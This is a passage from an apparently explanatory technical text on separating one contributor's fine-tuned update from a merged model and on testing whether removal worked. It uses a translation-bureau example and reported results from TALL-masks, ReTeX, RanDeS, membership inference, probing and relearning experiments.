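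Unmerge had almost no effect. On the networks trained from scratch, accuracy on the removed images stayed at 97% or higher, when it should have been 75%. The random images had no directions unique to them, so stronger edits lowered accuracy on the removed and retained images together. On pretrained networks, matching the reference on the removed images lowered accuracy on the retained ones by 13 points.

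The relabelling methods reached scores of up to 0.96 on this test, but they made the removed images easier to identify. An attack that tries to tell removed images from retained ones was right 84% to 88% of the time, compared with 63% to 68% on the retrained networks. Someone with access to the edited network could use such an attack to find out whose data the owner had removed.

A further experiment is closer to what a small bureau might face. Tang and colleagues removed half the images of each tree class and kept the other half. These are the results for pretrained networks, with principal components for Unmerge:

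| Network | Removed half | Retained half | New tree images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 99.9% | 100.0% | 74.0% |
| Retrained reference | 74.2% | 100.0% | 74.8% |
| SalUn | 83.1% | 99.0% | 69.2% |
| Unmerge | 67.1% | 67.1% | 48.4% |

Unmerge weakened the network's knowledge of trees in general, including the tree images it was supposed to keep. SalUn protected the retained half of the tree images but did not remove enough of the other half. Unmerge had the highest tug-of-war score in this experiment, up to 0.97, but that score barely reflects the weaker knowledge of the retained tree images because they are only 2.6% of all the retained images.

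Tang and colleagues propose a score that a bureau could calculate before it edits anything:

separability = share of forget variation captured × (1 − average overlap)

In networks trained from scratch, the directions chosen for all the trees captured 43.8% of the variation and had an average overlap of 0.611, which gives a score of 0.17. The random images scored 0.07. A score lower than that of a random sample is a sign that Unmerge will not work. But the half-classes also scored 0.17, so a high score does not guarantee that the edit will spare someone with similar data.

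All these experiments used data from a single collection, and none had separate principals, so applying their results to the bureau is an inference. Suppose a fourth translator, Dora, also works on medical leaflets. If Carol leaves, an edit based on her typical inputs would probably make the model worse at Dora's work too, because those inputs don't distinguish her work from Dora's. If Carol, Anna and Bruno all translated the same general mix of documents, the edit would either do almost nothing or make the model worse for everyone who stayed.

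In both cases, the retrained reference would keep most of Carol's skills but lack the details found only in her leaflets, such as a client's name or an unpublished dosage table. Those details may be what she most wants removed. An edit that targets what her texts have in common is likely to miss them, but her recorded task vector would include them, so principals with ordinary data have the most to gain from keeping records.

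## Getting the departing principal's own model back

Removal does not give Carol her own assistant back. If the bureau has her recorded task vector, it can rebuild the assistant by adding that vector to the base model. A vector estimated for removal is a poor substitute, because it only has to make the model worse at her work. NegMerge, for example, can produce a vector that is mostly zeros.

A backup of Carol's fine-tuned model is exact, but it lacks anything the bureau's model learned after the merge. If the translators spent a year correcting the shared assistant and the bureau trained the merged weights on those corrections, Carol's backup would still make the old mistakes.

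The bureau could subtract the weights it saved at the merge from the current ones and add the difference to Carol's backup. However, that difference also contains what the model learned from Anna's and Bruno's corrections, and it may not suit a model without their updates. For example, in the two-weight network with output u·v, the merged model has u = 2 and v = 3, while Anna's own model has u = 2 and v = 1. If later training raises u to 3, the merged model's output rises from 6 to 9, but the same change raises the output of Anna's model only from 2 to 3. If the bureau kept Carol's corrections, fine-tuning her backup on them is safer.

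Without a backup, she has to get her model out of the merged weights.

### Selecting one principal's weights with TALL-masks

TALL-masks gives each principal a mask that switches off merged weights unhelpful to their task. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024) began *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* with an experiment on why merged models lose accuracy. They divided the weights of a CLIP image model at random into eight equal groups and fine-tuned it for eight tasks, letting each task change only its own group. No two task vectors changed the same weight, so adding the vectors together kept all their values intact.

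| Fine-tuning | Specialists | Merged model | Share of specialists' accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8% | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| Separate groups of weights | 89.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |

The merge lost about as much accuracy as an ordinary one. Overwriting can't explain this loss, so it must come from how the updates act together, as when Anna changes only u and Bruno changes only v. In this experiment, it is easy to recover a specialist exactly by keeping its task's group of weights and resetting all the others to their base values.

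In an ordinary merge, the task vectors overlap almost everywhere, and no mask can return one of them exactly. Wang and colleagues look for the closest match. Let τ(merged) be the plain sum of all the task vectors. For principal t, they choose the mask m that minimises the total size of the errors,

Σ |m · τ(merged) − τₜ|

where the sum runs over all the weights. Each weight is a separate decision. If the mask is 0, the error is |τₜ|. If it is 1, the error is |τ(merged) − τₜ|, which is the size of everyone else's combined update. So the mask should keep a weight when

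|τₜ| ≥ |τ(merged) − τₜ|

The recovered model is the base model plus the entries of τ(merged) that the mask keeps. For the three four-weight updates used earlier to explain subtraction, the sum is (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4), and the rule gives Anna this result:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's update | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bruno's and Carol's together | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
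| Anna's mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovered update | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In practice, Wang and colleagues multiply the right-hand side of the rule by a number λ between 0.2 and 0.6, which they choose for each task on validation data. A smaller λ keeps more weights, and since every λ they tried was below 1, their masks generally keep more than the closest match would. With λ = 0.4, Anna's mask becomes (1, 1, 0, 0) and her recovered update becomes (0.3, 0.2, 0, 0). The second entry now has the wrong sign, and the total error rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

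The method works very well on image tasks. These are average accuracies for 20 tasks and two sizes of CLIP:

| Model | Smaller CLIP | Larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.1% | 65.1% |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 60.6% | 74.0% |
| Summed task vectors with masks | 90.6% | 93.7% |
| TIES-Merging with masks | 91.1% | 93.9% |
| Separate specialists | 91.3% | 94.7% |

With masks, the models kept about 99% of the specialists' accuracy. In the largest language-model test, T5-large kept a little less, 96% to 97.5% over eleven tasks.

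The masks also save space. Twenty copies of the smaller CLIP take up 57 gigabits, or about 7.1 gigabytes. The base model, the merged update and twenty masks together take up 8.2 gigabits, or about 1 gigabyte.

### Recovered performance and recovered weights

Anna's recovered update, (0.3, 0, 0, 0), is very different from her original one, (0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.1). The difference between them is more than half as long as the original. The only nonzero entry, 0.3, is her 0.4 plus Bruno's 0.1 minus Carol's 0.2, so if she leaves with this model, she also takes a little of their work.

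The recovered update is also unsuitable for removing the departing principal's contribution from the sum. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4), while Bruno's and Carol's updates add up to (−0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3).

Two models that each get 91 out of 100 pictures right can still disagree on as many as 18 of them, if they make their mistakes on different pictures. This may not matter much for an image classifier, but Carol wants the assistant that had learned her clients' preferred terms, and a model with the same average score could have lost some of those.

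### Rebuilding a model by adding an offset

EMR-Merging (elect, mask and rescale) also gives each principal a mask. As Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model*, it builds one shared update from the signs and sizes of all the task vectors. Each principal's mask then selects entries from the shared update, and a separate step rescales them. Unlike TALL-masks, it has no settings to tune.

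Jung and colleagues propose a different method, called ReTeX, which adds a correction to the merged weights. They start by rearranging the merging formula to isolate one person's model:

θ(Carol) = (1/λ(Carol)) · [θ(merged) − (1 − Σλᵢ) · θ(base) − Σ λⱼθⱼ]

The first sum includes all the principals, and the second includes everyone except Carol. The formula is exact, but it requires everyone else's model. Jung and colleagues therefore trained a system to supply the two things the formula needs for each layer, a number to multiply the merged weights by and an offset to add. In many types of layer the multiplier settled close to 1, so they fixed it at 1 and kept only the offset:

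θ(Carol) ≈ θ(merged) + β(Carol)

A full-sized offset could make this exact, since β could be the difference between the two models. To save space, ReTeX instead builds each layer's offset from two thin matrices, as LoRA does. All the principals share one matrix, and a small generator produces the other from a short list of numbers that identifies the principal.

Training repeatedly picks a principal at random and adjusts the generator, the identifying numbers and the shared matrices to reduce

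‖θ(merged) + β − θ(original)‖²

This took about 54 minutes on one graphics card for eight image models. It needs the principals' original weights, because it learns to reproduce them, but none of their data.

ReTeX can also guess from each input which specialist to rebuild. Carol doesn't need this step, because she knows whose model she wants, but it affects the published scores. With eight image tasks, the guesses were right 98.9% of the time. Accuracy was 92.2% with guessing and 92.6% when Jung and colleagues supplied the correct task, compared with 92.9% for the original specialists. These are the results with guessing for the smaller CLIP model, with a plain average as the merge:

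| Number of tasks | Base model | Plain average | ReTeX | Original specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48.3% | 66.3% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 61.0% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| 30 | 55.5% | 59.1% | 91.2% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 46.8% | 47.8% | 81.5% | 90.8% |

With 50 tasks, the plain average was hardly better than the base model, but ReTeX kept about 90% of the specialists' accuracy. Recovery was harder when the tasks were alike. For eight groups of bird species from one collection, the plain average scored 60.9%, ReTeX 71.3% and the specialists 78.1%. Some of the gap between ReTeX and the specialists may come from rebuilding the wrong specialist, since pictures of different birds are hard to sort into the right group.

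On seven language tasks, ReTeX averaged 86.6%, compared with 88.8% for the original specialists, but the scores differed widely on two of the tasks. On WSC, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the original model scored 79.2% and the recovered one 48.0%, below the 52.8% of an ordinary task-arithmetic merge. On Winogrande, a similar test, the original scored 74.7% and the recovered model 95.0%. An exact copy would have matched the original on both. Two competing methods also scored above 90% on Winogrande, so the original's score there may not be comparable with the others.

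Jung and colleagues investigated the poor result on WSC by slightly changing the weights of several specialists. This changed many more of the WSC specialist's answers than the other specialists' answers. A recovered model can therefore have weights close to the original's and still behave differently on a sensitive task. Carol should compare the recovered assistant with her original on her own leaflets before she deletes the original.

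### What the masks and offsets have to store

Wang and colleagues conclude that merging preserves the information each task needs. But somebody has to compute the masks from the original task vectors and train ReTeX on the original models. If Carol deleted her model before anyone did this, neither method can help her, because the merged weights alone don't determine her update. Unlike SIFT-Masks, TALL-masks also needs the originals again whenever someone joins or leaves.

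Even in the experiment with separate groups of weights, the merged update is not enough to recover the departing principal's model. It contains all the original numbers but doesn't show which of the eight tasks each number belongs to. Recording that takes three bits per weight, because three bits can distinguish eight possibilities.

For a model with a billion weights, each mask takes about 125 megabytes. That is small compared with the model, but it can still hold a lot of information about Carol's update.

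A calculation with idealised updates suggests how much of the resemblance comes from the mask. Suppose eight people's updates consist of independent random numbers from the same bell curve. If we add them up and apply the TALL-masks rule without λ, the recovered update has a cosine of about 0.58 with the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. If we instead replace the merged update with fresh random numbers of the same typical size as one person's update, and keep each number that is closer to the original entry than zero is, the cosine is still about 0.54. The fresh numbers contain nothing from any of the eight people, so all of that resemblance comes from the mask.

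If a few very large entries dominate each real update, adding the updates together will obscure those entries less than it obscures these random numbers, and the merged weights will contribute more. Repeating Wang and colleagues' accuracy tests with random numbers in place of the merged update would show how much more.

In a related comparison, they replaced the merged update and masks with a pruned copy of each task vector, containing only its largest entries, with the same total storage. For 20 tasks, the pruned copies kept 91.2% of the specialists' accuracy on the smaller CLIP and 96.1% on the larger one. The merged update with masks kept 99.2% and 98.9%. The comparison slightly favours pruning because it leaves out the space needed to record where the surviving entries belong. So the merged update helps, but separate compressed copies keep most of the accuracy without it.

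ReTeX's recovery module can hold more weights than the merged layer it works on, although the module is described as light. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights. Jung and colleagues use thin matrices with an inner dimension of 256, and found that the list of identifying numbers should have about one entry per task. For eight tasks, the generator then has 8 × 768 × 256 weights and the shared matrix has another 256 × 768. The total is 1,769,472, three times as many as the layer itself. With the merged layer included, ReTeX stores four layers' worth of weights, compared with eight for storing every specialist separately. A more compact version, ReTeX-E, has a smaller generator and scored 92.0% on eight tasks.

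ReTeX's generator is a single linear layer, so if the identifying list has at least as many numbers as there are principals, the generator can hold an independent matrix for each principal. In that case, ReTeX stores a compressed copy of the difference between each specialist and the merge rather than predicting that difference.

In one comparison, Jung and colleagues kept the base model with a separate, unmerged LoRA adapter for each of the eight image tasks, and used the same guessing step to choose between them. This scored 89.3%, compared with 90.5% for EMR-Merging and 92.2% for ReTeX. If Carol's work already exists as an adapter, keeping a copy of it would be much simpler than training a system to reconstruct her model.

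### Parameter superposition

A different approach is to transform each model before adding it to the others, so that a key can later bring one of them back. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, call this parameter superposition. For each layer, they multiply principal i's weight matrix Wᵢ by the inverse of a key Cᵢ and add up the results:

W = Σ WᵢCᵢ⁻¹

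To retrieve principal k's matrix, they multiply the sum by that principal's key:

WCₖ = Wₖ + Σ WᵢCᵢ⁻¹Cₖ

The sum on the right covers everyone except k. It is noise from the other models, and it never disappears completely.

The simplest key is a random list of plus and minus signs, one for each input to the layer. Flipping a sign twice restores it, so the same list works for storing and retrieving. If Anna's key is (+, −, −, +), Bruno's is (+, +, −, −) and Carol's is (−, +, −, +), and their earlier updates are the weights leading to one output, then the stored sum is (0.7, 0.6, −0.2, 0.4). Applying Anna's key gives (0.7, −0.6, 0.2, 0.4), which is even further from her update of (0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.1) than the plain sum was.

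The benefit appears when a layer has many inputs. Suppose a layer has 1,024 of them, and another person's weights would each add 1 to the output. Without keys, those weights add 1,024 in total. With a random sign on each, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically around √1,024 = 32 in either direction. In general, for a layer with M inputs and K stored models of similar size, Cheung and colleagues show that the noise in the output is roughly

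√((K − 1)/M)

times as large as the output would be without noise. For 20 models and 1,024 inputs, that is about 14%. This estimate assumes that many inputs each contribute a little. If one input dominates the output, there is nothing to cancel it.

The experiments trained all the models inside one set of weights, switching keys between tasks, instead of merging finished models. Each of the 50 tasks used images of handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different way. At the end, accuracy on the last ten tasks averaged 97.6% with sign keys and 61.8% with ordinary training. In the largest network, with 2,048 units in each hidden layer, accuracy on the first task was almost unchanged after the other 49. Smaller networks forgot more, which is consistent with the formula.

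Each extra model needs only one sign per input to each layer. Another version uses complex numbers and reached 97.2%. It doubles the size of the shared weights but needs just one extra number per layer for each model. Arbitrary rotations, the most general keys, worked slightly better in small networks but can take up as much space as separate models.

### Superposing fine-tuned models with RanDeS

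Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *RanDeS*, apply the idea to task vectors from models that people have already fine-tuned. Before adding the vectors, RanDeS transforms each one in two ways. It randomly rearranges the updates among layers of the same type, and it flips the signs of random columns. If Oₖ stands for principal k's transformation, the retrieved model is

θ(base) + λ · (τₖ + Σ Oₖ⁻¹Oⱼτⱼ)

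where the sum covers everyone except k. When λ is 1, this is exactly principal k's model plus noise. A computer can regenerate the transformation from a random seed, so each additional model needs almost no storage beyond that one number.

The transformations don't shrink anyone's update. With 20 principals whose updates are equally long and perpendicular to one another after the transformation, the noise is √19, or about 4.4, times as long as the update that Carol wants. The retrieved weights are therefore very different from her original ones. Even so, the accuracy for 20 image tasks on the larger CLIP was almost the same as that of the specialists. In this table, one unit of storage is the size of the whole base model:

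| Method | Accuracy | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 73.8% | 1.00 |
| TALL-masks | 93.2% | 5.82 |
| RanDeS | 93.5% | 1.81 |
| Separate specialists | 94.2% | 16.25 |

The storage figure for TALL-masks seems too high. Judging by their numbers, Zhou and colleagues counted a whole byte for each mask entry, although one bit is enough. Wang and colleagues' own count for 20 tasks is about 2.4 times the size of the base model. RanDeS still needs less, and its storage stays at 1.81 no matter how many models one adds.

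For eight smaller CLIP models, RanDeS reached 89.9%, compared with 90.3% for the specialists and 69.8% for task arithmetic. For eight text models based on Flan-T5, it matched the specialists' average of 86.4% with a quarter of the storage. It saved almost no storage when the specialists were already small LoRA adapters, because the base model then takes up nearly all the space.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the other people's updates cancelling each other. This may be only part of the explanation, because Ilharco and colleagues found that most task vectors for different image tasks are already nearly perpendicular, which leaves little to cancel. Parameter superposition suggests that the transformation also breaks the match between an update and the inputs it was trained to respond to, so the noise affects the output less even when it is just as long.

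Zhou and colleagues also list easy removal among the advantages of RanDeS. This holds if someone has kept the departing principal's original update, because they can transform it again and subtract it from the stored sum. The retrieved copy can't be used this way. Applying Carol's transformation to her retrieved update, noise included, gives back the entire stored sum, so subtracting the result would delete everyone's contribution. Deleting only her seed stops the bureau from retrieving her model in the usual way, but her update stays in the sum as noise in everyone else's models, and anyone who kept a copy of the seed could still retrieve her model.

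### Keeping a small basis instead of one merged model

*Towards Reversible Model Merging for Low-Rank Weights* (Alipour and Amiri, 2025) presents Reversible Model Merging, a method that stores a few shared components instead of a single merged model. The method can approximately rebuild each person's adapter from these components.

Suppose that at one position in a layer, three people's adapters contain the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). These lie on one line, so the method can store them as the average (2, 4), the direction (1, 2), and the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, one for each person. If the third pair, Carol's, were (3, 5) instead, one direction would no longer fit all three exactly, and the method would return a nearby point.

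A LoRA adapter of rank r has two thin matrices, and the method treats each row of one and each column of the other as a separate list of r numbers. For every such position, it collects the lists from all n adapters, subtracts their average, and finds the p directions that reproduce them with the smallest total squared error. These are the principal components. It then stores the average, the directions and each person's coefficients, which takes

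(p(r + n) + r) / (rn)

of the space needed for all the separate adapters.

Alipour and Amiri tested this on eight RoBERTa models, each fine-tuned for a different language task. They compressed each model's update to rank 16 and rebuilt it from two or three directions. They also tried adapters trained with LoRA from the start. The scores are averages over the eight tasks:

| Method | Storage | Compressed updates | LoRA adapters |
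|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 100% | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 13% | 31.7 | 40.6 |
| Two directions | 50% | 57.2 | 51.4 |
| Three directions | 69% | 72.2 | 58.6 |

The method did much better than task arithmetic, but task arithmetic was a weak baseline here. To save space, it was applied separately to the two thin matrices of each adapter, which creates the cross terms described earlier.

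Recovery was also very uneven across tasks. With three directions, the score on RTE, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 78.0 to 48.7, while the score for recognising duplicate questions stayed at 87.2. A principal whose update differs from the others can lose almost everything, even if the average score looks acceptable.

"Reversible" therefore overstates what the method achieves at these settings. After the method subtracts their average, eight arbitrary adapters need seven directions to be reconstructed exactly. At rank 16, the formula gives 144% for seven directions, so storing the eight adapters separately would take less space. Four directions would need 88%. With a fixed number of directions, the percentage falls as more people join, but those directions then have to represent more adapters.

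In the same experiments, the simpler method of compressing each person's update to rank 16 took less storage than Reversible Model Merging and was much more accurate. Updates compressed to rank 128 scored 85.3 on average, and those compressed to rank 16 scored 83.8 with an eighth of the storage. Reversible Model Merging with three directions, applied to the rank-128 updates, used 52% of the storage and scored 60.6. If Carol may one day want her assistant back, the bureau could make a rank-16 copy of her update before the merge and give it to her.

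## Testing what remains after separation

Suppose the bureau says its model no longer contains anything of Carol's. If it rebuilt the model by merging only Anna's and Bruno's recorded updates, the removal is exact by construction, and Carol only needs evidence that the bureau followed the procedure. If it estimated her contribution and subtracted it, she has to test the model. No single test detects every kind of residue, and most results mean little unless she compares them with results from a model that never had her contribution.

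Carol's access to the model limits what she can test. Measuring accuracy only requires asking the model questions. Membership inference, which guesses whether given data were used in training, usually also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to words. Reading the network's activations, training it further or storing it at lower precision requires the weights. If Carol can only use the bureau's website, she may be testing a filter on the model's answers. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call such filtering output suppression and distinguish it from removal.

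### Removing examples or removing a concept

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) write in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different aims. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, where the goal is to match a model trained on everything else. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, where the goal is to match a model that never trained on any instance of it.

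Carol is asking for untraining, so a good translation of a typical leaflet does not show that the removal failed. It would if the bureau had promised a model with no medical knowledge.

The choice of test material can be made more exact with a memorisation score, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work:

memorisation = Pr(correct, trained with the example) − Pr(correct, trained without it)

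The probabilities are taken over many training runs with different random seeds. Suppose models trained on Carol's leaflets translate "take twice daily" correctly in 99% of runs, and models trained without them do so in 98%. The score is 0.01, so even a perfect removal would hardly change how often the phrase is translated correctly. For a client's unusual product name, the figures might be 95% and 5%, which gives a score of 0.90. Product names are therefore much better than dosage phrases for testing removal.

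One can calculate the same difference for an example that belongs to someone else, such as Dora, the other translator of medical leaflets. If only Carol's leaflets covered inhalers, removing them should also make the model worse at Dora's first inhaler leaflet. This decline appears in the reference too, so Dora cannot blame it on a careless removal.

### Accuracy on the leaver's material

The simplest test is to ask the cleaned model and the retrained reference the same questions about Carol's leaflets. If the cleaned model gets 90% right and the reference 60%, some of her contribution probably remains. If the cleaned model gets only 20%, the bureau has removed too much.

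A cleaned model can have the same average score as the reference model and still retain part of the contribution that was meant to be removed. Suppose the test has 90 ordinary sentences and 10 product names. The reference model gets 60 sentences and no names right, while the cleaned model gets 52 sentences and 8 names right. Both score 60%, but the cleaned model still retains most of the names.

The result also depends on how the model is questioned and how its answers are scored. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested the measures themselves by training 60 versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. Half learned 400 facts from TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors, and the other half trained on similar material without those facts. A good measure should score every model in the first half above every model in the second.

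Word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one ranked 79% of such pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Its score is low partly because an answer can share many words with the correct one and still get the fact wrong. Extraction strength, which measures how little of a passage the model needs before it completes the rest word for word, ranked 92% correctly. The truth ratio, which compares the probability of the correct answer with those of similar wrong answers, ranked 95% correctly.

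Rephrasing the questions can matter even more. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrases raised the scores of supposedly cleaned models up to tenfold. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning in language models by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment that recovered 54% of the removed knowledge by adding automatically optimised text to the questions. It also cites a finding by To and colleagues that knowledge removed by negation in task arithmetic was easier to recover than knowledge removed by gradient ascent, possibly because the subtraction has to stay small to keep the model useful.

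But an attack can be too strong to be a valid test. One kind adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which don't have to correspond to any words. According to Ren and colleagues, this can make a model produce text it has never trained on, because the attack supplies the information. Carol should run any such attack on the reference as well, and count only what it recovers from the cleaned model but not from the reference.

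Accuracy for the people who stay needs the same care. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2025) removed classes from image classifiers and found that many methods kept high average accuracy on the remaining pictures but often lost more accuracy on those most like the removed ones. An average over all the bureau's work could similarly hide damage to Dora's leaflets.

### Why zero can be a bad score

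Zero is the right score only where the reference would also score zero, as it would for a long random account number. A phone number may not meet this condition. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a particular phone number may still produce it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like.

As with negation, too low a score can also reveal the removal. If the bureau's model translates leaflets from forty companies but produces nonsense for the forty-first, anyone can guess that the forty-first company asked to have its contribution removed.

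Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on a TOFU task. In this table, "forgetting" is higher when the model reveals less of the removed material, and "privacy" is higher when its results on membership-inference tests are closer to the reference's:

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
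| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the removed data with ordinary training on the rest. NPO and SimNPO are gentler variants of gradient ascent. GradDiff forgets the most and has the worst privacy score, even worse than that of the model before removal. SimNPO comes closest to the reference on forgetting and has the best privacy score of the eight methods.

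Dorna and colleagues combine the three columns into one score, on which the reference gets only 0.58 and SimNPO 0.53. The reference scores low because models get a higher forgetting score for revealing less than the reference does. The distance from the reference in each column is more informative for judging a removal.

The same method can also give very different results in different experiments. In the table, NPO leaves the model's usefulness intact. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, applied NPO to another TOFU task, and general usefulness fell from 0.76 to 0.11 over ten passes through the data. Dorna and colleagues had tried 27 settings for each method and chosen among them partly by general usefulness.

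### Membership inference

Membership inference relies on models usually predicting their training examples better than new ones. Carol needs two comparable sets of leaflets, one that the bureau used in training and one that it did not. She measures the model's loss on each leaflet, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. She then counts how often a used leaflet has a lower loss than an unused one. If the model predicts both sets equally well, this should happen about half the time.

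These figures are invented. The cleaned model and the reference each translate the dosage instructions correctly in three of five used leaflets, so they have the same accuracy. Their losses on ten leaflets are:

| Model | Five used leaflets | Five unused leaflets |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 | 1.5, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4 |
| Reference | 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 | 1.4, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.5 |

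There are 25 ways to pair a used leaflet with an unused one. The used leaflet has the lower loss in 12 of these pairs (48%) in the reference and in 21 (84%) in the cleaned model. This increase points to residue, even though the cleaned model translates no more of the used leaflets correctly.

Ten leaflets are too few to be sure. If the labels "used" and "unused" had nothing to do with the losses, there would still be about a 5% chance (12 of the 252 ways to assign them) of a result of 84% or more. Carol should repeat the test with more leaflets.

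If the bureau had used gradient ascent to push the loss on every used leaflet above 5, the used leaflet would have the lower loss in none of the 25 pairs. An outsider could then identify every used leaflet by picking the one with the higher loss in each pair. A figure near 0% is therefore as bad as one near 100%, and the target is the reference's result.

The unused leaflets have to be similar to the used ones in subject, date and style. If they were all written after Carol left, new drug names might make them less predictable for any model, and the test would show "residue" in the reference model too. Averaging over leaflets can also miss a single memorised name. Membership inference is suited only to checking the removal of examples. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model can show no sign of having trained on the chosen examples and still have learned the whole concept from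 others.

### Reading the activations

A network turns each input into lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. The activations might still show what the network learned from Carol even if its answers no longer do. To test for this with a linear probe, the tester records one layer's activations for many labelled inputs and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from them.

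Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, used probes on image classifiers after removing whole classes. The four methods in this table had reduced ordinary accuracy on test pictures of the removed classes to less than 6%. These are the probes' accuracies on the same classes:

| Network | CIFAR-10, one class removed | CIFAR-100, ten classes removed | Tiny-ImageNet, twenty classes removed |
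|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Retrained reference | 77.4% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 62.3% | 54.7% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that many methods mainly break the connection between the activations and the final layer and leave the information in place. They show that changing only the final layer can bring accuracy on the removed classes close to zero without reducing it on the others. Carol should therefore ask which layers the bureau edited.

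Probe accuracy has to be judged against a reference network that never trained on the removed class, because features learned from other pictures can also distinguish that class. On CIFAR-10, a probe recognised the removed class 77% of the time in such a network, and less often in networks treated with SCRUB or NegGrad+. When Gao and colleagues removed a single class from CIFAR-100, the probe even did better on the retrained network (85.2%) than on the original (75.0%). Evidence of residue is much clearer on Tiny-ImageNet, where the probe scored at least 24 points above the reference for every method in the table.

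Results for language models are less settled. Dorna and colleagues found that models probed in a somewhat different way did badly on every measure and showed little clear trend. Ren and colleagues compared a model's activations for three groups of invented authors: removed, retained and never seen. After unlearning, the activations for retained and never-seen authors were still close together, but those for removed authors had moved far away from both. The model could evidently still distinguish the removed authors from the others.

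This suggests a test that requires only the model's answers. The tester asks a question about Carol's material alongside an ordinary one. In similar experiments, including a question about removed material stopped models from answering the ordinary question too, as though it had triggered a refusal to answer anything. A model that never had Carol's data should have no such trigger.

### Restoration by further training

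If the bureau has only suppressed Carol's contribution, a little further training may bring it back. The tester trains copies of the cleaned model and the reference in the same way, then compares how quickly they improve. Both will improve, since any model can learn from examples, but the cleaned model will improve faster if some of Carol's contribution remains.

Suppose both models correctly recall 10% of the product names at first. After the same brief training, the reference recalls 30% and the cleaned model 60%. Dorna and colleagues would divide the reference's gain by the cleaned model's, which gives 20/50 = 0.4. They cap the ratio at 1, which means the cleaned model learned no faster than the reference.

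They applied this to a collection of about 400 cleaned language models, excluding those that had lost too much usefulness or failed the measure in question. The average ratio was 0.68 with knowledge measured by extraction strength, 0.48 by word overlap and 0.43 by the truth ratio. Many models that seemed clean therefore regained the material faster than a model that had never had it.

Ha and colleagues did a similar experiment on image classifiers, with five example pictures for each removed class. Before the attempt, every treated network in this table recognised less than 9% of the removed training pictures. Afterwards they recognised:

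| Network | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 58.7% | 44.6% |
| Boundary Expand | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| UNSC | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| SalUn | 95.3% | 11.7% |
| Spotter, weak setting | 62.1% | 88.3% |
| Spotter, strong setting | 0.2% | 3.0% |

Boundary Expand had hidden the classes without removing them. SalUn's 11.7% is not a success, because that network also recognised only 23% of the pictures it was meant to keep. Spotter is Ha and colleagues' own method, and its strong setting is designed to scatter the activations of the removed pictures, which makes restoration much harder than in the reference. This protects well against restoration, but it also makes the network easy to distinguish from one that never had the class.

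When a test trains the model on the same material it is testing for, it is hard to tell recovered knowledge from new learning. Ren and colleagues describe a stricter design that trains on some of the removed facts and tests others that do not follow from them. For example, learning one arbitrary product name cannot teach a model a different one, so if the other names also come back, they were probably still in the weights. The survey also reports cases in which training on harmless related text restored removed material, so a bureau that keeps updating its model should repeat the tests after each update.

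### Storage at lower precision

Rounding a model's weights, for example to 4 bits, can undo a removal that consists of many small changes. Here is an invented layer with four weights whose output is their sum. Carol's update added 0.12 to one weight, and the bureau tried to cancel its effect by lowering all four by 0.03:

| Model | Weights | Output | Weights rounded to tenths | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
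| Before removal | 0.42, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.32 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Cleaned | 0.39, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 | 1.20 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Reference | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.2 |

At full precision the cleaned layer's output is exactly right. After rounding, its weights are identical to those of the layer before removal.

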